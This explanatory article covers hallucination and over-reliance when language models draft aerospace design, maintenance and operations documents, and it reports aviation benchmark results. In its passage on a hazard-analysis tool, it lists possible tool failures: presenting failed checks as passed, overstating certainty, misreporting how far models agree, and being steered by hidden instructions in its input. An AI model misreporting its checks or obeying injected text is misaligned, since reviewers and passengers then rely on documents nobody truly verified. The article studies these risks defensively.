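# Hallucination and over-reliance when language models are used in aerospace engineering and operations

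## Language models, aerospace documents and the two risks

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned patterns from large amounts of text and produces new text one piece at a time by predicting what comes next. ChatGPT is the best-known example. Aerospace companies, airlines and aviation authorities have begun to use LLMs to draft, search and summarise technical documents, such as design analyses, maintenance manuals and pilots' pre-flight briefings. *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026), which presents a set of test questions on aviation rules and airport ground operations, describes a growing number of proposed uses, from documentation and training material to customer assistants.

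This use of language models carries two risks, hallucination and over-reliance. A hallucination is a fluent statement, presented as fact, that is false or that its supposed source does not support. Over-reliance means accepting a tool's output when it is wrong. Neither does much harm alone. An engineer who strikes out a false torque value loses only a minute, and blind trust in a tool does no harm if the tool is always right. An accident needs both, so a model's error rate is a poor guide to safety unless one also knows how its users respond to the errors.

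### How a language model produces text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next, picks one (usually with some randomness), adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. After the words "tighten the bolt to", a number and a unit of torque are very probable, because maintenance text nearly always continues that way, but the calculation does not include looking up the correct number.

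The probabilities come from training, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides into two main stages. In pre-training, developers run the model through billions or trillions of examples and adjust the strengths of its internal connections to reduce its mistakes. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer.

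Fluency and truth part company in the first of these stages. Grammar, spelling and the house style of a maintenance manual follow patterns that recur across a great many documents, so a model learns them well. An individual fact may follow no pattern at all. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turned this observation into a bound. They take a mixture of plausible statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and sort it with the model's own probabilities: any statement above a certain threshold counts as valid. If err_sort is the share that this procedure sorts wrongly, and err is the share of errors in the text that the model generates, then

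err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements among the plausible ones. The term δ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and its training text assign to the statements above the threshold. Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after ordinary pre-training. For a person's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If the model has no means of telling the right date from the others, its sorting is close to random, err_sort is close to one half, and the bound approaches 1, which means that nearly every such birthday it produces will be wrong. A related result is that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect the model to give false answers on at least 20% of birthday facts. Torque values and part numbers resemble birthdays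 in having many plausible candidates, one right answer and little pattern, though that is an inference from the theorem and not a measurement.

The bound applies to models fresh from pre-training, even if the training text contains no errors. It does not make errors inevitable in every product, because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that always answered "I don't know" would never be wrong. They attribute the scarcity of such answers to the way developers score models. Most tests award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of answering a question correctly, a guess therefore earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the people who grade answers during post-training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged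 ones, which rewards a confident tone whether or not the content is sound.

In an example from the Kalai paper, three popular models of May 2025, working without web search, were asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. They gave three plausible machine learning titles, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007. None had the right title or year, and nothing in the wording indicated the errors. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that hallucinations had generally become less likely since the start of 2025, but that mistakes on more complex tasks were still common.

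### What retrieval adds

A model's training data ends at some date and probably doesn't include a company's internal documents. *Building Trust in the Skies* (2026), which proposes a safety-analysis system, argues that, as a result, a model on its own has no information about recent airworthiness directives (an authority's orders to correct an unsafe condition), and a safety engineer cannot trace its recommendations to a source.

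Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual remedy. Software divides a document collection into passages and indexes them. When a user asks a question, a search step selects the best-matching passages and gives them to the model with the question. The model writes its answer from these passages, and many products include a link to each source. The model still predicts tokens, but it is far more likely to produce the correct number because that number is now in the text it is continuing.

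The search may still return a passage from the wrong manual or from a superseded revision. If the collection does not contain the answer, the model may fill the gap from its training. Even when the search returns the right passage, the model may garble it. Kalai and colleagues state that their analysis also covers search-and-retrieval systems. Bengio and colleagues count retrieval among the methods that reduce failures, but they find that no combination of methods yet delivers the reliability that critical domains require.

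### Four kinds of wrong output

Wrong answers differ in how a reader could discover them. The four examples that follow are invented.

An assistant can state a false fact. For example, a mechanic might ask for the tightening torque of a fuel-pipe coupling and get the answer 43 newton-metres, when the value in the manual is 34. The mechanic can catch this error by checking the right page of the manual.

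A language model can invent a citation. For example, an engineer might use a model to draft a statement on how a cabin seat meets the fire rules, and the model might cite an advisory circular (a guidance document from an aviation authority) that the authority never issued, with a number, date and fitting title. A search would reveal this in a minute, but a reader may well take the reference as a sign that somebody has already checked. *Building Trust in the Skies* lists references to non-existent regulations among the errors of models, even those that developers have specially tuned for a technical field.

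An assistant can quote a manual accurately and still give the wrong procedure if the page applies to a different aircraft. Two aircraft of the same type may carry different parts because the manufacturer changed the design midway through production or an owner modified one later. Manuals handle this through "effectivity", a list of the serial numbers to which each page applies. Suppose the assistant quotes, word for word, the procedure for replacing a hydraulic pump on aircraft 001 to 120, but the aircraft in the hangar is number 133, which has a newer pump. The mechanic who follows the link will find the sentence exactly as quoted and wrongly conclude that the procedure applies, unless he also checks the effectivity or the revision date.

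A language model can omit a hazard without stating anything false. For example, it might draft a hazard analysis, the structured search for ways in which a system could cause harm, for a satellite's thrusters. The draft covers a leak, a valve that sticks open and a valve that sticks closed, but leaves out a software fault that fires a thruster at the wrong moment. Checking the draft's statements would not reveal the omission, so the reviewer has to identify the missing hazard from his own knowledge.

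The torque value and the circular are clearly hallucinations. The pump procedure is also one if the question was about aircraft 133, because the source does not support the answer for that aircraft. The omission falls outside the definition because it is not a statement, so a test that scores only the sentences a model has written will miss it, however serious it is.

### Over-reliance and its relatives

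Under-reliance, the opposite of over-reliance, means rejecting a tool's output when it is right. An engineer who redoes every correct summary by hand loses the time the tool was meant to save. Dismissing a correct warning that two drawings conflict may have worse consequences.

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a tool matches the tool's actual reliability on the task at hand. Reliability can vary by task, since the same assistant may be good at finding the relevant chapter and poor at reproducing a part number. Knowing how often an assistant is right helps an engineer decide how much checking is worthwhile, but he still has to check the answers to find the wrong ones. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 95 are right, and an engineer who knows this rate rejects five at random. On average, he will still accept 4.75 of the five wrong answers.

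Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, so that a person follows its errors or assumes all is well when it raises no alert. It is one cause of over-reliance; another is not knowing how often the tool fails. Bengio and colleagues summarise research on older, non-AI automation, in aviation and other settings, which found that users overlooked problems the system failed to flag and acted on its incorrect advice. They also cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The experiment did not involve aerospace work, but checking an answer against a manual also takes extra effort.

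### Three families of documents

The documents at stake fall into three families, with different authors and different readers.

Design and certification data include requirements, drawings, stress calculations, test reports, hazard analyses and assurance arguments (written arguments, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe). Engineers at the manufacturer and its suppliers write them. An authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves an aircraft's design and authorises company staff to do part of that work. For a satellite, the customer, often a space agency, reviews the design documents, and no aviation authority issues a comparable certificate. The people who build the vehicle use these documents, as do the engineers who design repairs and modifications to it for decades afterwards.

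The second family is maintenance manuals, task cards and records. The manufacturer writes the manuals, and the authority approves some parts, such as mandatory inspection limits, and accepts others. An airline or repair organisation breaks the manual down into task cards for individual jobs and approves these itself. Mechanics work from the cards and sign for the work they have done. An authorised person then releases the aircraft to fly. The signed papers become the aircraft's records, which inspectors and later owners rely on. Much of the material in these first two families is approved data, meaning design, repair or maintenance information that an authority, or an organisation it has authorised, has accepted as a basis for work on an aircraft, although a wrong sentence could still get through that approval.

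The third group is operations manuals, checklists and flight briefings. The manufacturer writes the flight manual, which the authority approves. The airline writes its own operations manual, some parts of which the authority also approves, and adapts the manufacturer's checklists for its crews. For each flight, a dispatcher, usually using software, assembles a briefing with the route, the fuel figures, the weather and the NOTAMs, which are official notices about matters such as closed runways and faulty navigation aids. The pilots read the briefing shortly before departure, and no authority sees it first. In spaceflight, the operations team writes the procedures, and flight controllers follow them.

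### Where the industry uses language models in 2026

Public statements on "AI" in aerospace are hard to interpret because the term covers several technologies. An article in Aerospace America calls it an umbrella term whose definition is still changing. The article also quotes Gregory Roth, incoming chair of a working group on AI at the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, who believes that language models rely on probabilistic approximations, which are unacceptable in safety-critical settings. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How AI is already changing commercial aviation* covers route planning, predictive maintenance and image inspection but doesn't mention language models. The UK Aerospace Technology Institute's *AI for Aerospace* (2026) also covers a range of uses, from exploring design options to detecting defects.

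Predictive maintenance software uses sensor readings, such as engine vibration, to estimate whether a part is wearing out. Inspection software marks possible dents or cracks in photographs. Both raise false alarms and miss defects, but neither composes paragraphs or cites regulations, so their success is not evidence about language models. Some products combine such software with language models. Lufthansa Technik, the German maintenance company, sells a tool that finds recurring defects and uses generative AI (the wider class of programs that produce text or images) to prepare the data.

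Among manufacturers, Boeing has given the most detail. *Shaping AI for the Sky* (2025) reports more than 70 generative AI applications, including a coding assistant and a chat platform that has let employees query company data since 2023. The article also includes results from predictive maintenance and visual inspection, so readers need to separate the language model results from the rest before citing it. Boeing says that it trains its models to hold back when data is lacking and that its systems prioritise linking each response to a trusted source. These are the right aims, but the company published no error rates with them.

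Airbus (2024) described a trial of an assistant that workers could ask about the instructions for building aircraft, for example which torque spanner an operation needs. On 28 May 2026 the company announced a partnership with the French developer Mistral AI. Airbus (2026) lists possible uses that include automating the production of technical documents for commercial aircraft and helicopters, and supporting engineers during development, test and certification. The company said that some of these uses had already begun but did not identify them. Dubois reports in *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* that the manager who leads the company's AI fast track expects advances in maintenance documents and in assistance to pilots in flight.

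The clearest claims about maintenance come from vendors. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Veryon launches AI-powered AIRE platform to enhance aircraft maintenance and reliability* (2025) presents a generative AI product that lets technicians query maintenance publications. Bluetail (2026) sells a service that answers plain-language questions about an aircraft's records, links to the underlying document, and flags missing dates and signatures. Its announcement does not specify the type of model. Airlines' statements are less substantial. An undated Lufthansa Group page describes a ChatGPT-based assistant, then under construction, for searching cargo-booking manuals. It also describes an idea from an internal competition for using a language model to convert NOTAMs into machine-readable form.

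Authorities use language models themselves. The US Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent body, launched a chatbot for its employees in 2025. Its Volpe Center, which built the system, describes it as a way to apply language models to "mission critical tasks". The FAA's *N 1370.52 Generative AI Tools and Services*, a notice to staff and contractors, ties their use of generative AI to existing rules on information technology and data protection. Auto Connected Car News' *USDOT Plans on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Write Regulations* (2026) reports second-hand that the department intends to draft regulations with AI. Critics quoted in the article worry about hallucinations. The outlet adds that the department has 4,000 fewer employees than before, with over 100 attorneys among those lost, which leaves fewer people to review the drafts.

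## How a wrong statement can reach an approved document

A false statement from a language model becomes approved data, or a line in a pilot's briefing, only after several people have read and accepted it. Each of them checks it against a manual, a requirement, a regulation or their own memory, and will miss the error if that source does not contradict it. The false statements traced below are invented examples. The analysis draws on the text of the rules and on ordinary industry practice, so it can show where an error might pass but not how often one does.

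### A requirement in design

Suppose an engineer specifying a computer for an aircraft gives a language model a description of the electrical system and asks for draft requirements. One of them is that the computer shall keep working through a 50-millisecond power interruption. This requirement is too weak, because switching between generators on this aircraft can interrupt the supply for 200 milliseconds.

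The engineer reads the draft first and checks it against his general knowledge. He would immediately strike out a figure of 50 seconds. But 50 milliseconds is plausible, so he will catch that error only if he goes back to the electrical description, and he used the tool to avoid that work.

Colleagues then review the requirement. *What You Need To Know About Qualifying Tools For DO-254 Programs*, by Lange, Reeve and Wiltgen, describes DO-254, the design standard for airborne electronics, as requiring several layers of review and verification, depending on how critical the equipment is. Reviewers usually check whether a requirement is clear, testable and traceable to a higher-level one. The 50-millisecond requirement is clear and testable. Its trace link would expose the error if the higher-level document contains the figure of 200 and the reviewer reads that figure instead of just confirming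 that the link exists.

After the review, later checks use the wrong figure as their standard. The designer fits a capacitor that can keep the computer running through a 50-millisecond power interruption. The test engineer cuts the power for 50 milliseconds, the computer keeps running, and he records a pass. Both have done their jobs properly, because they were verifying the computer, which means comparing it with its requirements. Checking whether the requirements themselves are right is a separate task, called validation. A test with the aircraft's real generators would do this and expose the error, late and at some expense, but before anybody flew.

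In the last step, the approving reviewer compares the design documents with the certification rules and finds a requirement, a test and a passing result that agree with one another. The reviewer would have to doubt the figure itself to catch the error, and an authority examines only a selection of a design's documents in that depth.

A wrong material choice can also pass because the checks don't test the property that the draft got wrong. Suppose the draft recommends the aluminium alloy 7075 in the T6 condition for a bracket because it resists stress-corrosion cracking, the slow growth of cracks under steady load in moist air. In fact, T6 resists it poorly. The T73 condition of the same alloy resists it much better but is weaker. The stress engineer's calculation and a load test on a new bracket both come out well, since T6 is strong and neither check accounts for years of load in moist air.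 A materials specialist could find the mistake in minutes by comparing the choice with published corrosion ratings, but the document may never reach one.

### A torque value in a task card

In the earlier example of the fuel-pipe coupling, the manual gives a tightening torque of 34 newton-metres. A planner at a repair organisation asks a model to turn the manual's procedure into a task card, and the card gives 43 newton-metres instead.

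US and EU rules both base aircraft maintenance on the manufacturer's instructions. *§ 43.13 Performance rules (general)*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires anyone who maintains an aircraft to use the methods in the manufacturer's current manual, or others acceptable to the FAA. The corresponding EU rule, point 145.A.45 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021), requires a maintenance organisation to hold and use current, applicable maintenance data. *M.A.401 Maintenance data*, in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's version of these rules, includes airworthiness directives and the design holder's instructions in such data. The EU rule also requires the organisation to transcribe the data accurately onto its task cards or refer precisely to the relevant task in the manual.

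A card that gives the torque as 43 breaches the transcription rule from the start, but someone has to compare it with the manual to find out. A checker will miss the error if they only ask whether the torque looks reasonable, or if they open the page for a different serial number for which 43 is correct. A company can prevent this particular error by printing only a reference to the manual on the card instead of the number. The model might then cite the wrong task, but a mechanic is likely to notice if the page describes a different component.

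A language model may also change a maintenance instruction while rewording it. Suppose the manual says to tighten the coupling, wait ten minutes and tighten it again, and the model condenses this to a single tightening. Under the EU rule, an organisation may modify maintenance instructions only through a procedure in its exposition, the document that describes how it works. It must demonstrate that the change keeps or improves the standard of maintenance, and must inform the instructions' author. The condensed card is such a modification, but a planner who believes it is a transcription has no reason to start the procedure.

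The mechanic then compares his work with the card. He can look up the correct figure, because the eCFR's *§ 145.109 Equipment, materials, and data requirements* requires a US repair station to keep manuals, airworthiness directives and several other kinds of document current and accessible during the relevant work. (ARSA (2024), the US repair stations' association, reported an FAA proposal to drop this list, but the list was still in the regulation in August 2026.) However, the rule gives him no particular reason to open the manual when he already has a card. The CAA's *145.A.45 Maintenance data* also requires an organisation to keep the data it controls up to date. If an assistant searches its own copy of the manuals, somebody has to update that copy too.

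The system works well, but only if somebody, such as the mechanic, suspects a problem. The organisation must have a procedure for recording inaccurate, incomplete or ambiguous data and notifying its author. The CAA's *AMC1 145.A.45(c) Maintenance data* advises keeping the record until the author has clarified the matter.

EU rules require a method of capturing errors after a critical task, and EASA's training syllabus gives independent inspection and reinspection as examples. A second person looks at the finished coupling, or at the setting on the torque wrench, and normally compares it with the card. This catches a misreading of the card but not an error in the card itself, so a mechanic who had tightened the coupling to the correct 34 would fail the inspection. Authorised staff then release the aircraft once they have verified that the organisation has properly done all the work ordered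 and that no known non-compliance endangers flight safety. The error in the card does not prevent the release because nobody yet knows about it.

A missing inspection step is even harder to notice. The EU rule requires organisations to divide long or complex tasks into clear stages so that the record covers the whole task. If the model omits a stage, the card has no box for it, so the record looks complete once the mechanic has signed every box.

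An airline can also carry the error from a single card into its own maintenance manual. In the United States, paragraph (c) of section 43.13 in the eCFR makes the methods in an airline's manual an acceptable means of compliance unless the FAA has notified the airline otherwise. The FAA's *AC 120-77A* describes how airlines may use this provision. A mechanic who applies 43 newton-metres is then following an accepted manual. An auditor who checks his work against that manual will find nothing wrong, and would have to check the manufacturer's figure to find the error.

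In the EU, the aviation authority approves the first issue of a maintenance organisation's exposition and any later amendments beyond an agreed scope. It therefore approves how the organisation produces its cards, but its inspectors see the cards themselves only when they sample them.

### A limit in an operations manual and a line in a briefing

Suppose an airline flies two variants of the same aircraft, one with a tailwind limit of 15 knots for landing and the other with a limit of 10 knots. A language model drafts a revision of the operations manual and gives the limit as 15 knots for both.

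The employee who checks the revision compares it with the manufacturer's flight manual. If he opens the manual for the first variant, the numbers match. If the page also needs the authority's approval, the authority's reviewer compares it mainly with the operating rules, which require the airline to respect the flight manual's limits but do not state the limit for this aircraft. Pilots read the page next. One who has flown the 10-knot variant for years will probably question the new figure, but a recruit who learned the limit from the airline's incorrect manual is unlikely to notice the error.

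Experience won't necessarily reveal that an approved tailwind limit is too high. An aircraft that lands with a 12-knot tailwind on a long, dry runway uses more of the runway than usual but stops safely, both in the simulator and in service, so each such landing makes the wrong limit look right. The missing margin matters on a short, wet runway, perhaps years after the document was revised.

A flight briefing goes through fewer checks than an approved document. Suppose a NOTAM announces that the last 600 metres of a runway are closed, and a model omits the closure from its summary for a flight. The dispatcher could check the summary by reading all the NOTAMs, but the summary is meant to save that work. The pilots compare the summary with what they remember of the airport. No authority reviews it, and the flight departs within hours.

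Two further checks may still catch the omission. Software that calculates the landing distance will use the shortened runway if it gets its runway data from a source other than the summary. The airport's recorded information broadcast or the controller, neither of which relies on the summary, will normally mention the closure as well. If the airline fed the landing software from the summary, it would unintentionally remove the first check.

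### When the tool itself needs qualification

The rules so far apply to any text, whoever or whatever wrote it, but aviation software also has a rule about tools. DO-330, written jointly by the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE (the European edition is ED-215), covers tool qualification, which means producing evidence that a tool can be trusted for its job on a particular project. A tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output as the standard demands, so a tool whose output people do verify doesn't need to be qualified.

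The amount of evidence needed for a tool depends on what an error in it could do and on how critical the software is. In *Dissimilar tools*, Pothon sets out the criteria for airborne software, which separate tools that could insert an error into the software from tools that could fail to detect one. A language model that writes flight code would be in the first group. If engineers used it to examine test results instead, its typical failure would be to miss a fault.

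The FAS, a forum that the two standards bodies run for questions about aeronautical software, concluded that tools used to build or check another tool also need qualification at the four most demanding of the five qualification levels when nobody verifies their output. An engineer who has a language model write a checking program therefore can't treat that program as an independent safeguard just because it is ordinary, predictable code.

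DO-330 does not apply automatically to every aerospace document. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) brings it into use for airborne software, and EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* is largely harmonised with the FAA document. *DO-330/ED-215*, a guide by the software vendor AdaCore, explains that DO-178C, the airborne software standard, supplies the criteria for that field. LDRA, another vendor, quotes a passage permitting the use of DO-330 in other fields, including aeronautical databases and safety assessment. For a task card or a flight briefing, DO-330 can serve at most as a model.

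The principle is still worth borrowing because it forces a company to state whether it is relying on the tool or the reviewer. But qualifying a language model for open-ended writing would be very difficult, since nobody can list in advance everything it might write, so companies will almost always choose verification. A draft counts as verified on paper whether the engineer compared every figure with its source or skimmed it and signed, so the safety of the arrangement depends on how many errors the reviewer finds.

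### How many errors are left

A short calculation makes the dependence visible. The detection rate is the share of the errors in a text that a reviewer finds. The average number of errors left after review is

errors left = statements × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

The rates in this example are invented; later sections report measured ones. If a model drafts a document of 400 statements and gets 2% of them wrong, the draft contains 8 errors on average, and a reviewer who finds 90% of them leaves 0.8. If a better model gets only 0.5% wrong, the draft contains 2 errors on average. But if the reviewer has come to trust the tool and finds only half of them, 1.0 remains, slightly more than before.

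| Statements | Error rate | Detection rate | Errors in the draft | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2% | 90% | 8 | 0.8 |
| 400 | 0.5% | 90% | 2 | 0.2 |
| 400 | 0.5% | 60% | 2 | 0.8 |
| 400 | 0.5% | 50% | 2 | 1.0 |

The break-even lies at 60%. In general, if the error rate falls by a factor k and the detection rate was d, the new model leaves fewer errors as long as detection stays above

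1 − k × (1 − d)

With k = 4 and d = 90%, this gives 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 60%. The better the review was to begin with, the less it can decline before the gain from the better model is lost, so careful organisations have the most to lose from over-reliance. A reviewer who used to find 99% of the errors can drop only to 96%. For one who used to find 70%, the formula gives a negative number, so fewer errors get through with the better model even if the reviewer stops reading altogether.

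A reviewer can catch a smaller share of errors after a model improves without becoming less careful. Suppose ten drafts from the old model contain 64 obvious errors and 16 subtle ones. The reviewer finds all the obvious errors and half the subtle ones, so he catches 72 of 80, or 90%, and misses 8. Ten drafts from the new model contain only 4 obvious errors but the same 16 subtle ones. With the same care, he catches 12 of 20, or 60%, and again misses 8. The finished documents contain as many errors as before, even though the drafts contain a quarter as many.

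The calculation assumes, among other things, that errors are independent of each other. If they are, an average of 0.8 remaining errors per document means that about 55% of documents contain at least one, and an average of 1.0 means about 63%. But errors may come in groups, for instance when a model misreads a unit and repeats the mistake in eight places. If the reviewer notices such a mistake nine times out of ten and corrects every instance, the average is still 0.8, but nine documents in ten have no errors and the tenth has all eight.

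Independence matters even more when there are several checks. If two reviewers each find 90% of the errors, and what one misses has no bearing on what the other misses, together they would leave an average of 0.08 of the original 8 errors. The mechanic and the inspector in the torque example are not independent in this way. Both compare the work with the same card, so the second signature adds no protection against an error in the card.

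The formula also treats all errors as equally serious, although a wrong torque on a fuel coupling matters far more than one on a seat tray. It assumes the reviewer never turns a correct statement into a false one. It holds document length fixed, but a tool that writes quickly may encourage longer documents. At a 0.5% error rate, 1,600 statements contain 8 errors, the same number as the original 400 did at 2%. The formula does not count omissions. Human authors make mistakes as well, so a fair comparison would run the same calculation on drafts people wrote without the tool.

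### Hazards in the drafting tool

The arithmetic depends on the assumption that the reviewer gets the draft he thinks he is getting, with an accurate account of how the tool produced it. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when that assumption fails. They built a tool that uses a language model to help with hazard analysis, then applied it to a description of itself.

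Their method is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. It starts from the losses to avoid, such as deaths, and the hazards that could lead to them. The analyst then lists everyone and everything that controls the system and asks how each control action could be unsafe. An action might not happen, happen when it should not, come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or last too long or stop too soon. Each unsafe action leads to a safety constraint. In the tool, ordinary software creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, action and type of failure. The model has to fill in each entry or justify leaving it out, so it cannot silently skip a combination once it has listed the controller and the action.

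When applied to itself, the tool listed 13 losses, 15 hazards and 156 unsafe actions, each with a constraint. Tetteh and colleagues publish nine of the hazards. Several would put errors into the document or break its structure. The tool might fabricate a safety standard or cite one from an unrelated field, carry details over from an analysis of a different system, lose the links between a constraint and the hazard behind it, or save a corrupted file. Other hazards are that an instruction hidden in the input might steer the analysis or suppress a hazard, and that confidential material might leak.

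The other three affect what the reviewer believes about the document. An analysis that failed its automatic checks might go out as though it had passed. The tool might present the result of a single run as settled, without disclosing that another run could give a different result. It might also misreport how far several models agree because it compares the exact wording of their answers. All three leave the statements in the draft unchanged but lower the detection rate, because an engineer who thinks a document has passed its checks will review it less carefully.

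Tetteh and colleagues use this analysis to derive eight principles for running such a tool. These principles include logging every call to the model, recording the exact model version, treating outside text as data, never as instructions, and withholding the distributable report until the automatic checks have run. An engineer can override a failed check only by writing down a reason.

These rules are sensible, but the evidence that the analysis yields them is weaker than it first appears. Two strong models produced all eight when they analysed the tool, but their instructions already contained the eight principles. Runs in which two weaker models were not given the principles are better evidence. The models raised six of the eight in one such run and an average of 4.7 over three. These counts come from a keyword search, which agreed only moderately with a language model that judged the same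 texts. No practising safety engineer has scored the analyses, and the hazards are possibilities that the tool generated, not failures observed in use.

Tetteh and colleagues also tested whether instructions change what the model writes. They wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as invented citations and overconfident verdicts, and scored the answers from 0 to 2. A set of 21 specific rules, including a ban on inventing standards, raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest raised it only to 1.05. The gain from the specific rules is large, but the researchers measured it with their own scoring scheme.

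The tool's automatic checks would have caught some of the errors traced earlier but not others. They compare cited standards with a reference list, which does protect against the invented circular. They also flag vague wording such as "adequate" or "timely" and require a constraint to contain something measurable. A requirement to survive a power interruption of 50 milliseconds is measurable, so it would pass even if the right figure was 200. One model's list of losses for the automatic landing of an unmanned aircraft begins with death or injury to the aircraft's occupants, although such an aircraft normally carries no one.

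An orderly method does not guarantee a thorough analysis. Tetteh and colleagues gave five models the same three systems (a car's emergency brake, an infusion pump and the unmanned aircraft). The model that listed the fewest unsafe actions averaged 45 per system, and the one that listed the most averaged 183. The longer lists may contain padding, and without an expert's list for comparison, nobody can say how many of the extra entries matter. But an engineer who receives only the shorter list sees a table that looks complete.

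## Error rates on aviation and aerospace question sets

To estimate how many errors remain after review, we need to know what share of a model's statements are wrong to begin with. Many of the published figures come from question sets, in which researchers ask a model questions with known answers and report the percentage it gets right. These tests are easy to run and repeat, but they don't directly measure the error rate in a draft the model writes.

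### How a question set measures a model

Most sets use multiple choice, because software can then mark the answers without any judgement. The model sees a question with four or five options and has to name one letter. It earns a point if the letter matches the key. A guess can earn a point too. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected score with m options is

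score = k + (1 − k)/m

If a model guesses blindly whenever it does not know the answer, a score of 75% on four-option questions means that it knows two-thirds of the answers (k = 2/3). It does not know the answer to a third of the questions, even though it gets only a quarter wrong. The share it knows may be even lower, because models can often rule out an option or two and so guess better than chance.

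Choosing a wrong option on a multiple-choice question also differs from hallucinating in free text, so the share of wrong answers can be higher or lower than the rate of false statements in a document. For the fuel-pipe coupling whose manual gives 34 newton-metres, a question might offer 28, 34, 43 and 52. A model that picks 43 is wrong, but the question's author supplied that figure and the format left no way to decline. If the same model wrote the task card in its own words, it might refer the mechanic to the manual and give no number, which would be harmless. It might also give a figure that was not among the options, or give the right torque with an invented task number.

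In most of these tests, the models had no manual to consult, so the scores measure what the models retained from training. In a product that uses retrieval, that knowledge matters mainly when the search fails.

### Operating rules and ground handling

Pre-Flight, the question set by Brooker and Hughes, covers airport ground operations, international and US rules, and a little general knowledge. Brooker and Hughes restrict it to business operations that are not safety-critical. Brooker wrote its 300 questions with a small group of practitioners from air traffic management, ground handling and commercial flying. They drew on ground operations safety manuals, US federal regulations and the annexes of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards. One published sample question is about the order in which to clear snow from four aircraft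 stands when the crew can clear only one at a time.

Each model answered every question once, with its supplier's default settings and a standard prompt. In the results of 29 June 2026, which cover 44 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first with 82.7% (248 of 300 questions). GPT-5 scored 80.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored 79.0%. A compressed version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 reached 77.3% on local hardware, which matters to companies that cannot send confidential documents to an outside supplier. The lowest score was 25.3%, about what guessing would give.

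The ranking of the top models is uncertain. The scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 differ by seven questions out of 300. The standard error of the best score is 2.2 percentage points, so its true value probably lies between 78% and 87%. GPT-5.4, a later model than GPT-5, scored only 75.7%.

Pre-Flight scores have risen slowly. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 64.0%, and a January 2024 version of GPT-4 scored 66.0%. When Brooker and Hughes tested 13 models in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet led with 74.7%. Over the next fifteen months, the best score rose by eight points, which cut the share of wrong answers by about a third. As of early October, no scores seem to be public for models released after June 2026.

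The average hides large differences between subjects:

| Subject | Questions | Mean failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| US (FAA) regulations | 51 | 53.0% |
| Complex ground scenarios | 4 | 33.9% |
| General aviation knowledge | 8 | 30.2% |
| ICAO rules | 85 | 23.5% |
| Airport ground operations | 152 | 22.7% |

These rates are averages over the 31 models tested on the current version of the set, including weak ones. GPT-5.5, the best model, failed 17.3% of all questions, so the 53.0% average for US rules overstates how often it would be wrong about them, unless its mistakes were heavily concentrated there. Brooker and Hughes suggest that models do well on international material because the industry publishes so much of it. But US regulations are also free to read online, so availability cannot be the whole explanation.

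### Faulty keys, a weak human baseline and leaked questions

Some of the models' apparent errors on US regulations are mistakes in the answer key. Brooker and Hughes noticed that on certain questions nearly all the models chose the same "wrong" option, and that this option matched the regulation better than the key did. They corrected the key for two questions, one on the definition of "operational control" and one on who must brief the captain about weather and faulty facilities (the dispatcher). With these corrections, every model but one gets both questions right. They have marked a few more questions for experts to re-examine, including one on the difference between a clearway (an area beyond the runway over which an aircraft may begin its climb) and a stopway (a surface on which it can stop after an abandoned take-off).

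Wrong answer keys could explain only part of the high failure rate on US regulations. All 31 models failed nine questions, eight of which concerned US regulations. If all eight keys were wrong and every model had chosen the true answer, the mean failure rate on US regulations would drop from 53.0% to about 37%, still well above the rate for ICAO rules. Nearly every model also failed four other US questions that depend on figures the text-only test did not include. Brooker and Hughes keep these questions as a deliberately extreme challenge. An engineer would ask for the missing figure, but the scoring gives models no credit for doing so.

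One of the real failures came from a question about where ground staff must place safety cones around an arriving aircraft. Nearly all the models chose a cone at each wingtip, which is common practice, but the source manual makes only the cone under the tail mandatory. An experienced ramp worker would see nothing odd in the models' answer. It is wrong only for an organisation that works to that manual, but maintenance and operations documents contain many such local requirements.

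The comparison with people is much less reliable than the comparison between models. The figure of about 95% for experts comes from aviation professionals who answered some of the questions at an exhibition stand at the Airspace World 2025 trade event. The sample was small and self-selected, and the conditions were uncontrolled. If those visitors got easier questions, the real gap between experts and GPT-5.5 is smaller than twelve points. Professionals at work would also have the manual to hand, but neither the visitors nor the models had it.

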